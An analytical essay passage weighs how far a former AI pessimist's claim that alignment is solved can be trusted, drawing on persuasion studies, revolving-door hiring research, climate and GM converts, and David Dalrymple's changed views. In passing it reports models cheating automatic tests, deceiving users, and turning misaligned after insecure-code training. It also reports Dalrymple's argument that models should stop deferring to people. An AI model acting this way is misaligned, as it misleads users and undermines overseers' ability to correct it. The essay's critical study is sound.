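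*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also found that models could shift people's views, in this case by arguing for a candidate before national elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters toward her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. All these models were far weaker than those available in December 2026, so a current model deliberately used for persuasion might have a larger effect.

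An alignment researcher's situation differs from these experiments in several ways, some of which make a change of belief more likely and others less. The participants talked for minutes about a subject that most of them had not studied. An expert can spot false claims about alignment, knows the counterarguments, and usually asks a model for help with code or an experiment rather than talking to one instructed to persuade them. These differences should make a single conversation much less persuasive.

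A researcher, by contrast, may have thousands of hours of conversation with AI. Suppose the effect of a conversation fell steadily to 40% of its initial size in a month, and each conversation pushed as hard as the last. The combined effect would then level off at 1.7 times that of a single conversation if they were monthly, but at about 33 times if they were daily. People surely respond less to the hundredth repetition than to the first, so the daily figure is a guess at an upper limit. None of the experiments tested anything like years of daily use.

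The subject of the belief is also different. A voter who discusses an election with a model learns nothing about the election from the model's manners, but a researcher who spends a year with a patient, thoughtful and apparently honest model is collecting evidence about alignment itself, so not all of the resulting optimism is drift. The experience is decent evidence that current models mostly behave as their makers intend. It is much weaker evidence for the strongest claim, which concerns systems far more capable than people. Developers train models to be pleasant, and a model would probably be pleasant whether its goals were sound or it had only learned what people like to hear, so pleasant conversations, however many, have a likelihood ratio close to one for that claim.

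## What hiring records show about people who join the firms they judged

Participants in the experiments on taking sides argued their case for about an hour, which is far shorter than a career. In finance and regulation, stock analysts, credit raters and government lawyers make dated judgments throughout their careers, often in numbers, and later events show how good many of those judgments were. Economists have used records of these judgments to study the "revolving door", in which people go to work for firms they used to judge. Some studies find that people favored their future employers, while others find that employers hired the people whose judgments had been the most accurate or the toughest.

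### Favor before the move

Sell-side analysts work for brokerages and publish research on companies for investors. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) examined analysts who went to work for a company they covered. In their final year as analysts, they were more optimistic than their peers about that company's earnings, share price and prospects as an investment. They were also more pessimistic about companies that did not hire them. An early version of the study covered 299 analysts between 1999 and 2004, and the International Business Times reported that most of them changed their behavior in their final year as analysts.

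An analyst who honestly came to admire a company might both praise it and want to work there. To test for this, Lourie looked at analysts who worked elsewhere for at least a year before joining a company they had covered. According to Udland's *There's A Disturbing Pattern Of Wall Street Analysts Recommending Companies*, these analysts' reports did not change in their final year. This is evidence against lasting fondness as the explanation, but an analyst could still have changed their mind late and then applied for a job. Lourie does not completely rule out such innocent explanations.

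Credit ratings allow a sharper test because several agencies often rate the same company. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared the ratings of analysts who were about to move with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs but showed no sign of inflating other firms' ratings. Market measures of the hiring firms' credit quality also suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative. They should have become more informative if the analysts had learned something good about their future employers.

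Patent examiners show a similar pattern. A study by Tabakovic and Wollmann covered more than 10,000 American examiners and over a million applications from 2001 to 2015. The University of Chicago's business school reports that examiners who left to work in industry had granted 10–16% more patents to the companies they joined. They were also more lenient toward other firms near those companies, which might also have hired them.

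Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, examined whether analysts favor firms that might hire them. The analysts forecast the earnings of banks, some of which had stock research departments and so could have hired them. Their forecasts for these possible employers were relatively optimistic at the start of the year and relatively pessimistic at the end. A low final forecast helps a bank because the bank can then announce that it beat expectations. Analysts who favored possible employers in this way were more likely to move to a more prestigious firm.

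Favoring one AI developer can therefore look like pessimism. A researcher hoping to join a developer might praise its safety methods while insisting that its rivals' methods will fail. That would suit the developer, and the criticism of rivals would make the researcher sound independent.

### How a job prospect can reward accuracy

Employers also want capable staff, so anyone hoping for a job has a reason to judge well. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and the 24,406 ratings they issued between 2000 and 2009 for securities backed by mortgages and other loans. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank of the kind that sells such securities.

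A separate team at Moody's revises ratings after analysts issue them, so Kempf could measure each analyst's errors:

*inaccuracy = average of |rating three years later − initial rating|*

Kempf's 2017 working paper compares each analyst with others who rated the same type of security in the same half-year, so that analysts with easy assignments don't appear more skilled. Banks were 5.5 percentage points more likely to hire an analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than these peers, a 78% increase over the average chance of about 7%.

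Kempf's model of hiring shows how this could happen. An analyst with ability *α* makes an effort *e*, and the bank observes performance *y*:

*y = αe + ε*

Here *ε* is measurement error. The bank hires everyone whose performance exceeds a fixed standard. It wants ability but cannot separate ability from effort, so it rewards both. Analysts then work harder if the bank job pays much better than their current one. Kempf estimates that when an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38–44%.

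The incentive depends on how well the bank can measure performance. In the model, if the hiring rate stays the same but the spread of measured performance doubles, an analyst gains half as much from extra effort.

Kempf found favoritism in the same records. Optimism about a bank's securities raised an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, although optimism in general did not improve job prospects. ProMarket reports that analysts who left for these banks also became less accurate about their future employers' securities during their last year at Moody's. However, only 14 of these 66 analysts had rated their future employer's securities in that year, so the rest could not have favored that employer in their ratings just before they left.

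Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, often leave for firms that defend clients against it. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. As a group, the lawyers who joined these firms differed little from the rest, except that they obtained larger damages in cases where damages were awarded.

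The lawyers who joined firms specializing in SEC cases had been tougher while at the SEC. An increase from roughly the median to the 75th percentile on the study's measure of specialization was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Defense firms need people who know how the SEC builds a case, and lawyers can demonstrate that knowledge by building strong cases.

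An AI developer might likewise hire a severe critic because it needs people who can find flaws in its safety methods. A pessimist who wanted a job there might then do better to expose a bad solution than to endorse it. In that case, the prospect of a job would make false verdicts less common.

But deHaan and colleagues could not see the cases that lawyers chose not to bring, where leniency would be easiest to hide. They tried to address this by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly ignore, and found no extra leniency there. The watchdog group POGO replied that this kind of analysis may miss subtle effects, and *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the research on SEC staff as inconclusive. A pessimist could do a developer a similar hidden favor by not publishing a criticism.

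### Verdicts given shortly before a move

According to Kempf, the studies disagree partly because they examine different groups. Those that look only at people who had dealt directly with their future employer tend to find that they favored it, while those that include all movers tend to find that they were accurate or tough. An early version of the study by Cornaggia and colleagues found both toughness and favor in the same people. According to deHaan and colleagues, it found that raters who joined a firm they had rated tended to be tough, except in their last year.

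A pessimist's decision to join a developer is therefore a poor reason to distrust criticism they published five years earlier, but a much better reason to distrust what they said about that developer's work in the months before they joined. A declaration that alignment is solved would probably rely on results from one of a few companies, which would make it much like a rating of that company. If the speaker then went to work there, readers might need to discount the declaration as much as they would an employee's.

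The evidence on timing is weaker for the SEC. Lawyers in their last year at the agency were less likely to charge a chief executive, but their cases did not differ in damages or criminal proceedings. Only 15 of the lawyers who moved to law firms had cases both in their last year and earlier, and their results showed no clear change. A lawyer who is about to leave may also work less hard on a case because it will end too late to help with the next job.

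Listeners often do not know that a speaker is looking for a job. American brokerage rules required analysts to disclose this conflict of interest, but *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2014), the early version of Lourie's study, examined hundreds of reports by analysts who were about to move and found no disclosures. It identified only one case in which a regulator had acted. Jennifer Jordan of Wells Fargo Securities published three reports on the company Cadence without disclosing that she was pursuing a job there, which she then accepted. After she appealed her $12,500 fine, it rose to $20,000, with a two-year suspension from work as an analyst.

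The earlier odds calculation shows what a listener could gain by asking about job talks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a pessimist who declares alignment solved is in talks with a developer. If they are, there is a 10% chance that they would announce a solution whatever the truth; if not, the chance is 1%. A listener who began at 10% and knows nothing about the talks should end at 48%. That estimate should fall to 27% if the listener learns there were talks, and rise to 63% if they learn there were none. The listener should make the same correction if they learn of the talks a year later, when the pessimist takes the job.

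Past work in an industry seems to matter less. DeHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers. ProMarket reports that the 52 Moody's analysts who had previously worked at investment banks performed much like their colleagues. These results are mildly reassuring about researchers who have left a developer, although the role-assignment experiments suggested that a bias could outlast the role. Two older studies, however, found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who had worked in the industry were more supportive of its interests, though their political affiliations may explain that result.

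### How far finance resembles alignment

Kempf expects the findings about Moody's to carry over best to fields where outsiders can see how well individuals perform, personal reputation matters, and the hiring firms depend on skill. Alignment research meets the last two conditions but only partly meets the first, because a developer can check whether a researcher's experiments replicate but not whether a verdict about future systems is right.

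Company results test an earnings forecast within a year, and Kempf could judge ratings after three years. But a verdict on systems far more capable than people might go untested until long after the speaker had taken a job with the developer. In Kempf's model, measuring accuracy this poorly would remove most of the reward for it, while the developer could still see immediately whether the verdict was friendly. So the evidence that employers reward accuracy applies less well to alignment than the evidence of favoritism does.

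Analysts may also favor future employers most in judgments that events are slow to disprove. Horton and colleagues say the 2014 version of Lourie's study found that analysts gave future employers higher target prices and more optimistic recommendations, but showed no systematic bias in earnings forecasts. The published version does report biased earnings forecasts, so this evidence is only suggestive.

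The favorable studies also do not show that the people hired were right. Kempf showed that banks hired analysts who were more accurate than their peers, but many of the ratings in this period were badly inflated. A profession can be too lenient as a whole even if employers hire its best members. Nobody knows how tough the SEC lawyers should have been, so their toughness does not show good judgment. A pessimist who is more rigorous than other alignment researchers could likewise share an error with all of them.

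The effects on individual judgments may be fairly small. Examiners approved 63% of the patent applications in the study. If favoritism raised that rate by 16%, to 73%, it multiplied the odds of approval by about 1.6. The same increase in odds would raise a pessimist's false-verdict rate from 1% to only 1.6%. Even if true verdicts became no more likely, the listener in the original example would still end at 68% instead of 77%. But one patent is usually worth far less to a company than a famous pessimist's assurance would be to a developer, so the pressure on the pessimist could be much greater.

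## Converts in the disputes over climate and genetically modified crops

Some well-known people in the disputes over climate change and GM crops have announced that they were wrong, which analysts and regulators who change jobs seldom do. Their cases resemble a pessimist's reversal more closely than any hiring record does, because each of them contradicted their own public position on a scientific question.

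### Richard Muller and the temperature record

In July 2012 the Berkeley physicist Richard Muller called himself "a converted skeptic" in the New York Times. In *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, Muller (2012) wrote that three years earlier he had found problems in climate studies that made him doubt whether the world was warming at all. He now believed that it was, and that humans were "almost entirely the cause".

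Muller credited the Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature project, which he had founded with his daughter Elizabeth to check existing temperature records. Skeptics had complained that other groups used only a fraction of the available weather stations, that growing cities warmed the thermometers, that many stations were badly placed, and that scientists adjusted the data by hand. Muller's team used nearly all the stations, repeated the analysis with rural ones alone, compared good stations with poor ones, and automated the adjustments, and still found the warming. Its estimate for land over the previous 50 years was 0.911°C, only 2% below that of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, according to an Economist article that Climate Change Psychology (2011) reposted.

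Muller's evidence about the cause of the warming was weaker. His team tried to match the temperature curve of the past 250 years with simple mathematical functions, solar activity, world population and carbon dioxide, and carbon dioxide matched best by far. Muller acknowledged that a good match does not prove causation. PJ Media (2012) reported that the climatologist Judith Curry, who co-authored the project's first four papers, declined to put her name on this one.

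Independent evidence supports him on both points. Other groups had found the same warming years before, and the climate scientists at RealClimate (2011) compared the announcement to the headline "Man Finds Sun Rises At Dawn". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later reached a similar conclusion about the cause. Its best estimate in 2021 was that people had caused essentially all the warming since the late nineteenth century.

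Muller was therefore right, but a listener who already trusted the older records had little to learn from him. As the Christian Science Monitor wrote in *Prominent climate change denier now admits he was wrong*, "the difference now is the source". Someone who distrusted those records could learn more, though mainly from the new analysis. Muller's team had put its data and programs online, so a skeptic could check the work without trusting him.

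It is less clear whether Muller had ever been a skeptic. In *Medieval Global Warming*, Muller (2003) criticized the "hockey stick", a graph in which northern temperatures stay nearly flat for 900 years and then rise sharply. But he also wrote that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would probably prove to be "the greatest pollutant of human history". In *Global Warming Bombshell*, Muller (2004) went further and blamed the graph's shape on a mathematical error, since random data run through the same procedure also produced a hockey stick, but he again described himself as concerned about global warming.

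In 2008, Muller told the environmental magazine Grist that the next president needed to know the IPCC's view that people had probably caused most of the recent warming. He also said he had resigned from the Sierra Club in the early 1980s because its opposition to nuclear power would mean burning more fossil fuel. When a radio interviewer asked in April 2011 whether he was a climate change skeptic, he answered, "I don't think so" (quoted in Curry, 2011, *Scientists Often Pigeonholed by Political Debates*). Six weeks before he announced his "total turnaround", he told KQED, "I didn't really change my mind" (*Richard Muller*, 2012).

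These statements can be reconciled. Muller seems to have accepted the mainstream view in 2008, lost confidence in the temperature records a year or so later, partly because of leaked emails between climate scientists, and regained it by checking the records himself. If so, he doubted only part of the case, for two or three years. The equivalent in alignment would be a researcher who had criticized some well-known safety results but generally expected the problem to be solvable, and then announced a conversion. Such a person might have done excellent work, but would not be a longtime pessimist.

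Skeptics began to raise this objection only after they had seen his results. Legal Planet (2012) recalls that the commentator Steven Hayward had predicted the Berkeley project might "unravel the main prop of the climate campaign". After the announcement, Hayward quoted the 2008 interview and asked how much of a skeptic Muller had been. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Global Warming 'Skeptic' Never Really Was* used the same interview. The timing looks opportunistic, but the interview is real, so the objection is sound whatever the motive. Muller's critics on the other side had misjudged him too. Skeptical Science's *Climate misinformer* profile listed him among people who mislead the public about climate.

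Reputation is evidently a poor guide to what a convert used to believe. It is more reliable to check the person's earlier statements on the exact question, preferably before the person announces a change of mind, while nobody has a reason to reinterpret them.

Muller's losses were limited. His testimony to Congress in March 2011 turned him "from hero to villain in some skeptics' eyes", according to Scientific American's *I Stick to Science*, but he later told Appell (2017) that he got along very well with skeptics. He also gained admirers. Bill Clinton called him "a hero of mine", the Huffington Post reported, and Physics Today's *"Converted skeptic" physicist influences New York Times on climate science* (2013) described his "evolving special relationship" with that newspaper. He also had a book coming out the summer of his announcement.

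The project's donors had different interests. bhotimes' *Financial Support* (2012) reproduces a donor list showing $434,500 for the first phase. The Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation gave $150,000 of it. Its founder made his fortune in petrochemicals, and it had backed groups that deny climate change. A fund that Bill Gates created gave $100,000. Berkeley Earth also lists the natural gas industry's foundation among its donors, and gas companies might welcome concern about coal.

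Muller told KQED that the Koch foundation's grant came without restrictions and that his funders were "delighted" to have solid results. His conclusion looks like a statement against interest if the foundation wanted the opposite result, but an outsider can't tell from the donor list alone whether a finding was against its author's interest.

### Anthony Watts's promise

Anthony Watts, one of Muller's sharpest critics, had promised beforehand to accept his findings. Watts, a former television weatherman, runs the skeptical blog Watts Up With That. He had organized volunteers to inspect American weather stations, and argued that badly placed ones had exaggerated the warming. He visited the Berkeley team, helped it and shared his volunteers' data. *Watts, Surface Stations and BEST* (logicman, 2011) quotes his post of March 6, 2011, in which he promised to accept the project's result "even if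 it proves my premise wrong".

Watts broke his promise within the month. Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming* (2011) recounts that he dismissed a leaked early result from 2% of the stations because he wrongly believed it covered only Japan, and had to apologize. Muller then told Congress that poor stations did not seem to have exaggerated the warming. Watts sent a rebuttal and complained to Salon of "the injury done to me by Dr. Muller", as *How to make climate skeptics angry* (2011) reports. When the full results came out in October, he called them "just another rush to judgement, peer review be damned", according to thinc.blog (2011).

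Watts's complaint about peer review had some merit. Peter Thorne of the National Climatic Data Center also thought that seeking publicity before review had seriously compromised the project. But on the weekend of Muller's 2012 announcement, Watts himself released a rival draft that no journal had reviewed, without the station ratings that readers needed to check it. He had added the statistician Steve McIntyre as a co-author at the last minute. Within days, McIntyre conceded in Climate Audit's *Surface Stations* (2012) that his own analysis had not allowed properly for the time of day at which observers read the thermometers. Watts replied that the official records of those times were unreliable and that his team was working on the problem.

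Watts also had to contend with a 2011 study, on which he was second author, that found no significant difference in average warming between good and bad stations, as thinc.blog's *Dissecting Anthony Watt's Pathetic Climate Disinformation on PBS* (2012) points out. The study found errors in the trends of daily highs and lows, but they roughly canceled out.

If Watts had kept his promise to accept the result, his acceptance would have been more telling than Muller's conversion. He had spent years defending the opposite answer, and he made the promise before anyone knew the result, so nobody could have picked him afterwards from many possible converts. The promise failed partly because it was vague. Watts never said whether a preliminary result would count, whether a journal had to accept the work first, or which measure of warming would settle the matter, and each omission later gave him a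 reason not to accept the result.

A pessimist who wanted a future verdict on alignment to be credible could make a more specific promise, naming the experiment, an outside team to run it, the result that would change their mind and a date for responding. Even a detailed promise couldn't make acceptance automatic, because they would still need to be free to point out a real flaw that nobody had foreseen. But they would have to explain why the flaw mattered and why they had not thought of it earlier. Breaking the promise would also be evidence about their later objections. When Watts abandoned his, he showed that he might object to a result he disliked on grounds he would waive for himself, which was a reason to give his next objection less weight.

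### Mark Lynas's apology

Lynas (2013) apologized to the Oxford Farming Conference for having spent several years ripping up GM crops, in a speech that Lyons and colleagues later used in their experiment on conversion messages. His opposition had been public and combative, and not only about crops. According to a New York Times passage quoted in Achgut, in 2001 he threw a cream pie at Bjørn Lomborg, who disputes environmentalists' gloomier forecasts.

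How important he had been is less clear, because a convert's new allies have a reason to exaggerate his former role and his old allies have a reason to play it down. Lynas said only that he "helped to start" the movement. The Grocer, a trade magazine, wrote that he had helped to set up the anti-GM lobby, and a supporter of biotechnology in the Belfer Center's *Persecuting Biotechnology* credited him with "masterminding" the whole campaign. On the other side, GMWatch's *A Rebuttal to Mark Lynas's GMO Reversal* introduced him as a "one-time GMO critic" who had torn up crops "at least once".

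Lynas's knowledge matters more than his rank. He explained his change of mind by saying that he had "discovered science". The ISAAA's *Environmental Activist Apologizes for his Anti-biotech Role* (2013) adds that he had come to it through studying climate change. If so, he had opposed GM crops without knowing the research well, and his years of opposition show that he was committed, which is a reason to think him sincere, but not that he was hard to fool. Longtime pessimists about alignment have mostly read the technical work, and some have produced it. A reversal by one of them would therefore be more informative about the evidence than Lynas's was.

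Lynas also offered no new evidence. Muller produced an analysis that nobody had done before, whereas Lynas reported what he made of existing studies. His report was still useful to people without the time to read those studies, since a hostile reader had found them convincing. Biofortified (2013), a site sympathetic to the technology, suggested that his environmental values had stayed the same and led him to a different conclusion once he knew the science. A former opponent who keeps the same goals is a better witness on the facts than one who has abandoned those goals, because people whose goals change can switch sides without learning anything new.

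Lynas's former allies were scathing. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, ran the headline *Ex-environmentalist Lynas promotes pro-GM agenda* (2013). In *The Oxford Real Farming Conference 2013*, Tudge (2013) discussed the speech under the heading "GM and the corruption of science". But Lynas gained a far larger audience than most writers on farming have, and opponents of a Californian initiative to label GM food circulated the news of his conversion.

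Lynas later worked with the Cornell Alliance for Science, which promotes agricultural biotechnology with money from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The Alliance started in 2014, so a job there can hardly have motivated the speech, though he might have expected some opportunity to follow. Once he was working with the group, defending GM crops no longer went against his interests.

The evidence supports Lynas on safety. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier for human health than conventional ones. They also found that insect-resistant varieties had reduced insecticide use, as Lynas had said, but did not find that GM crops had made American yields grow faster. His declaration that "the GM debate is over" was reasonable about safety but too sweeping about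 the benefits. Safety studies also could not settle who should control the seeds.

### Patrick Moore and paid advocacy

Patrick Moore sailed on Greenpeace's 1971 voyage against American nuclear weapons tests, played a significant role in Greenpeace Canada, and left in 1986. According to Snopes, he has since worked for the mining, logging and nuclear industries and for makers of PVC plastic, among others. He also led a pro-nuclear coalition, described on the Thornburgh Forum's site as one that "unites unlikely allies".

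Greenpeace disputes both Moore's title and his motives. It says that three other people founded the organization in 1970, and it has published the letter in which Moore applied for a berth on its ship the following March. The Daily Caller News Foundation replies that Greenpeace's own website listed him among its "founders and first members" until about 2007. This quarrel has almost no bearing on whether Moore is right about reactor safety or anything else. The argument over Muller's past was more relevant because it concerned what he had believed, which affects how surprising his conclusion was.

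The charge about his motives matters more. The Washington Times' *Former Greenpeace insider Patrick Moore* (2014) quotes a Greenpeace statement saying that what Moore really saw in 1986 was "an opportunity for financial gain". Powerbase's *Patrick Moore* notes that he has given differing accounts of why he left. Neither point shows that an offer of money came before his change of mind. Industries like to hire persuasive former opponents, and a sincere one would suit them at least as well as a cynical one.

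A job taken after a conversion should lower the conversion's weight only to the extent that it helps distinguish compromised converts from honest ones. In the earlier odds calculation, a listener's estimate rose from 10% to 27% after an announcement by a pessimist with a 10% chance of being compromised. Suppose that 80% of compromised converts later work for the industry they cleared, compared with 40% of honest ones. The estimate should then fall to 20% if the convert takes such a job and rise to 44% if the convert never does. If both kinds of convert were equally likely to take these jobs, the estimate should stay at 27%.

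Moore's statements since he began taking industry money are a separate matter. An endorsement of nuclear power from a paid spokesman for the nuclear industry has a likelihood ratio close to one. His time in Greenpeace does not change that, because he long ago stopped losing anything by praising his clients. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams (2019), Greenpeace said he had worked for polluting industries "for far longer than he ever worked for Greenpeace".

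Audiences seem slow to make this adjustment. In March 2019 President Trump repeated Moore's claim that the climate crisis is "fake science" and called him a co-founder of Greenpeace. In 2022, 36 years after Moore left Greenpeace, the American Nuclear Society's news site was still using the connection, in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Former Greenpeace director explains his support for nuclear energy*.

Some of Moore's views hold up despite his pay. In the 2022 interview he called nuclear power the safest way to generate electricity. He was roughly right, since estimates of deaths per unit of electricity put it close to wind and solar and far below coal. Good evidence also supports his defense of GM crops on safety. On climate change, the evidence is overwhelmingly against him. His list of clients doesn't easily explain that view, because low emissions are one of the nuclear industry's main selling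 points.

Two of Moore's claims were largely correct, but his claim about the climate was badly misleading. Listeners who dismissed everything he said, or trusted it all because he was a former environmentalist, would have been wrong about at least one of them. They could only tell the good claims from the bad one by looking at the evidence for each.

### Why famous cases give no success rate

The cases of Muller, Lynas and Moore don't show that converts are usually reliable, even though two of them were right and the third was right about some things. People remember these three because each was useful to one side of a continuing argument, and that side repeated their stories and gave them platforms. Someone who changed sides without a striking confession, or whose new view soon proved embarrassing, would have been much less likely to become an example. No one knows how many such people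 there were, so we can't estimate the false-verdict rate from the famous cases, for the same reason that one convert picked out of fifty pessimists is weak evidence.

The stories also depend heavily on what converts say about themselves. Within six weeks, Muller described the same change both as a "total turnaround" and as no real change of mind. Readers who knew only one description would have judged the strength of his testimony quite differently from readers who knew only the other.

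These conversions added little to what a listener could have learned from prevailing scientific opinion. Muller was right about warming and Lynas about the safety of GM crops, but both had moved toward what most scientists in the field already thought. Moore rejected the prevailing view on climate and was wrong.

The first longtime pessimist to declare alignment solved would not have that support, since few alignment researchers now believe it is solved. Comparisons with Muller and Lynas therefore make such a declaration look better supported than it would be. A closer comparison would be a scientist who accepted a new and correct theory while most colleagues still rejected it, which none of these three did.

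## AI researchers who have changed their estimate of the risk

Unlike Muller and Lynas, David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, moved away from a view he had shared with many others in his field. His case is therefore a closer guide to how much weight a former pessimist's verdict on alignment would deserve. Until the spring of 2026 he directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The program rested on the assumption that nobody could trust very capable AI. Engineers would treat it "kind of like uranium", keep it in a sealed container, and release only products with a mathematical proof that they met a specification. Dalrymple now believes that AI models are becoming wise as well as capable.

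### From the seventies to under 5%

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple said that his p(doom) had been in the seventies in 2022 and was now under 5%. The best-documented reduction was in January 2026 and was reported by Transformer.

| When | Stated risk | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | In the seventies | p(doom), with no definition given |
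| Before January 2026 | 40–50% | Human extinction caused by AI |
| January 2026 | 5–8% | Human extinction caused by AI, even with no further progress on alignment |
| July 2026 | Under 5% | Five routes to catastrophe |

A fall from 45% to 6.5% cuts the odds by a factor of about 12, and a fall from 75% to 5% cuts them by a factor of nearly 60. Either would require strong evidence, though part of the larger fall may come from changes in what he was estimating.

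In July he assigned roughly one percentage point of risk to each of five dangers. The first is that he is wrong that advanced AI tends toward wisdom. The others are that solar farms crowd out the land people need for food, that somebody uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon, that a country attacks with an untested AI weapon, and that two powerful and violent coalitions go to war. Only the first is a mistake about alignment, so he puts the chance that such a mistake destroys humanity at around 1%, which is very low for someone who has already changed his mind twice on this question.

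Dalrymple's 5% excludes some outcomes that other people fear. He puts the chance of a dystopian but not catastrophic concentration of power at 20–30%. He also considers it "100% inevitable" that biological humans will gradually lose power to AI, and thinks this need not be bad. Someone who accepts his forecasts but regards permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe should have a p(doom) close to 100%.

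Dalrymple has not quite declared alignment solved, either. When the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, remarked that it was all solved, Dalrymple answered that "we're on track". If countries could coordinate, he would have them pause for about 12 years to bring the risk down to around 2%. Mostly, he is confident that known methods will suffice if the work continues. He also rejects part of the usual goal, because he thinks developers should stop training models to defer to people and let the models make their own moral judgments.

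### A general concept of goodness

Dalrymple's fears had come from AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go and became stronger than an earlier version that had learned from human games. He saw this as evidence that an AI system could become dangerously capable without absorbing any human values. Language models, by contrast, learn from human writing first.

In *Dialogue* (2026), a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple argued that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models had learned the "natural abstraction" of goodness. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because it reflects a real pattern. He compares goodness to the quadratic equation, which Chinese and Babylonian mathematicians both worked out. If goodness is like that, a model that resolves the contradictions in human moral ideas will get closer to it, and a more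 capable model will get closer still.

Dalrymple draws some support from experiments on "emergent misalignment". Researchers trained a model on examples of insecure computer code, and it then praised Hitler when asked about politicians. Dalrymple infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, so training a model in one virtue should improve its conduct generally. The experiments show that bad conduct can spread from one area to another, but not whether good conduct spreads as reliably, or whether the model's scale would still match human interests in situations no human writer has described.

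His theory also explains why some models behave badly. If a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes an automatic test, and cheating is one way to pass, the model learns to cheat. Dalrymple blames such training for the behavior of OpenAI's o3, which he calls "a pathological liar". He prefers training in which the model judges its own attempts against written principles. He says companies will limit the harmful kind of training because "a misaligned product doesn't sell". Labenz reasonably doubted this, since customers can only reject the misalignment they notice.

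In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a second written conversation with Vals from January 2026, Dalrymple (davidad) claims that present models are in the right "basin", meaning that they would probably end up good if they kept reflecting and improving themselves, much as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. He doesn't claim that they are already good enough to oversee the transition to superintelligence.

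This lets him admit that current models often deceive their users, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because he can count honest behavior as support and blame dishonest behavior on bad training. He does accept some setbacks. He called Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 "steps in the wrong direction" before Fable 5 put the series "back on track". A fairer test would be to forecast, before a model's release, how its training should change its rate of deception.

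The theory also rests on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Dalrymple says this is his central disagreement with Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence to pursue whatever goals it happens to have and to defeat any gentler rivals. Philosophers have argued about moral realism for centuries, and even if it is true, a machine that discovers the moral facts might not act on them.

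### Dalrymple as a witness

When Dalrymple made his January 2026 statement, he worked for a government agency and his program existed because people could not trust advanced AI, which makes the statement more credible. But changing his mind didn't require him to abandon that work. The program continues under Nora Ammann, and Dalrymple now wants its tools so that well-aligned AI systems can prove things to one another and form a defensive alliance. In April he announced a new line of research, "Alignment with Awakening", which gave him a professional stake in optimism. His January statement is therefore better evidence than the one he made in July.

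In the July interview, he urged staff at AI developers to drop training based on automatic tests and told them they could cite him because he had been such a committed advocate of formal proof. His past makes the advice more striking, but it gives no reason to think the training he recommended works.

Dalrymple's earlier beliefs weaken the case for giving his change of mind special weight. At eight he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and for the next ten to fifteen years he expected very intelligent machines to be very wise. He told Vals that about 14 years ago he wrote online that he was "just not worried about AI risk". He later retracted those comments and is now tempted to reinstate them. His pessimism began around 2016 and had lifted by 2025, so it lasted long enough to count but was much shorter than Yudkowsky's. He has returned to his first view on the subject,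 and people probably need less evidence to return to an old conviction than to form a new one. But he knows the arguments for both positions from having believed them.

Dalrymple told Alfour that recent models are "vastly more likely" under his beliefs of 1999–2012 than under those of 2016–2023. This likelihood ratio compares only two theories, both his own. A third theory, that models have merely learned what people like to hear, predicts the same conversations. Labenz had the AI model Claude Fable 5 generate an introduction to the podcast, which included the caveat that the model's agreement with Dalrymple was "predicted equally well" by his theory and by the rival one.

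Most of Dalrymple's evidence comes from such conversations. He has spent more than a thousand hours talking to models, and believes people with that much experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. He doesn't think question-and-answer tests can capture what he perceives. On the podcast he said the evidence was so empirical that "I can't even transfer" it, and that listeners would be wrong to update their views based on how convinced he is.

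People can reasonably rely on a perception that someone else cannot fully explain if there is some way to check it. A wine taster, for example, can prove their skill in a blind tasting. Safety researchers already build models with deliberate flaws to study them, so someone could give Dalrymple ten unfamiliar models, tell him that five had been trained to hide harmful goals, and ask him to pick out the five. Random guessing would identify all five once in 252 attempts. Success would give outsiders a reason to take his impressions of current models seriously, though it would not show that he could judge a system far more capable than himself.

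He openly acknowledges the danger of being influenced. In late 2024 he was publicly discouraging people from exploring models the way he did, and he still thinks some people should refuse to talk to them, as a hedge against "memetic compromise". He told Alfour that he would have stayed away from them himself if protecting his own judgment had been the priority. He took a week-long break in late 2024 and another in the spring of 2025, and during the first he asked other people whether he should continue.

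These admissions are easy to believe because they damage his credibility as a witness, but as with Reginald Harris's confession, they don't make the accompanying claims more believable. Knowing about a bias did little to protect the students and debaters in the role-assignment experiments from it. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a thousand hours with agreeable models would have persuaded Dalrymple whatever the truth. In the earlier odds calculation, even an outright declaration from him that alignment is solved should then raise the listener's probability only from 10% to 12.5%.

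The people around Dalrymple do not provide much independent support either. He says the AI researcher Andrew Critch also had a p(doom) between 70% and 80% in 2022 and is now below 50%, partly because of their conversations.

### Alfour's objections

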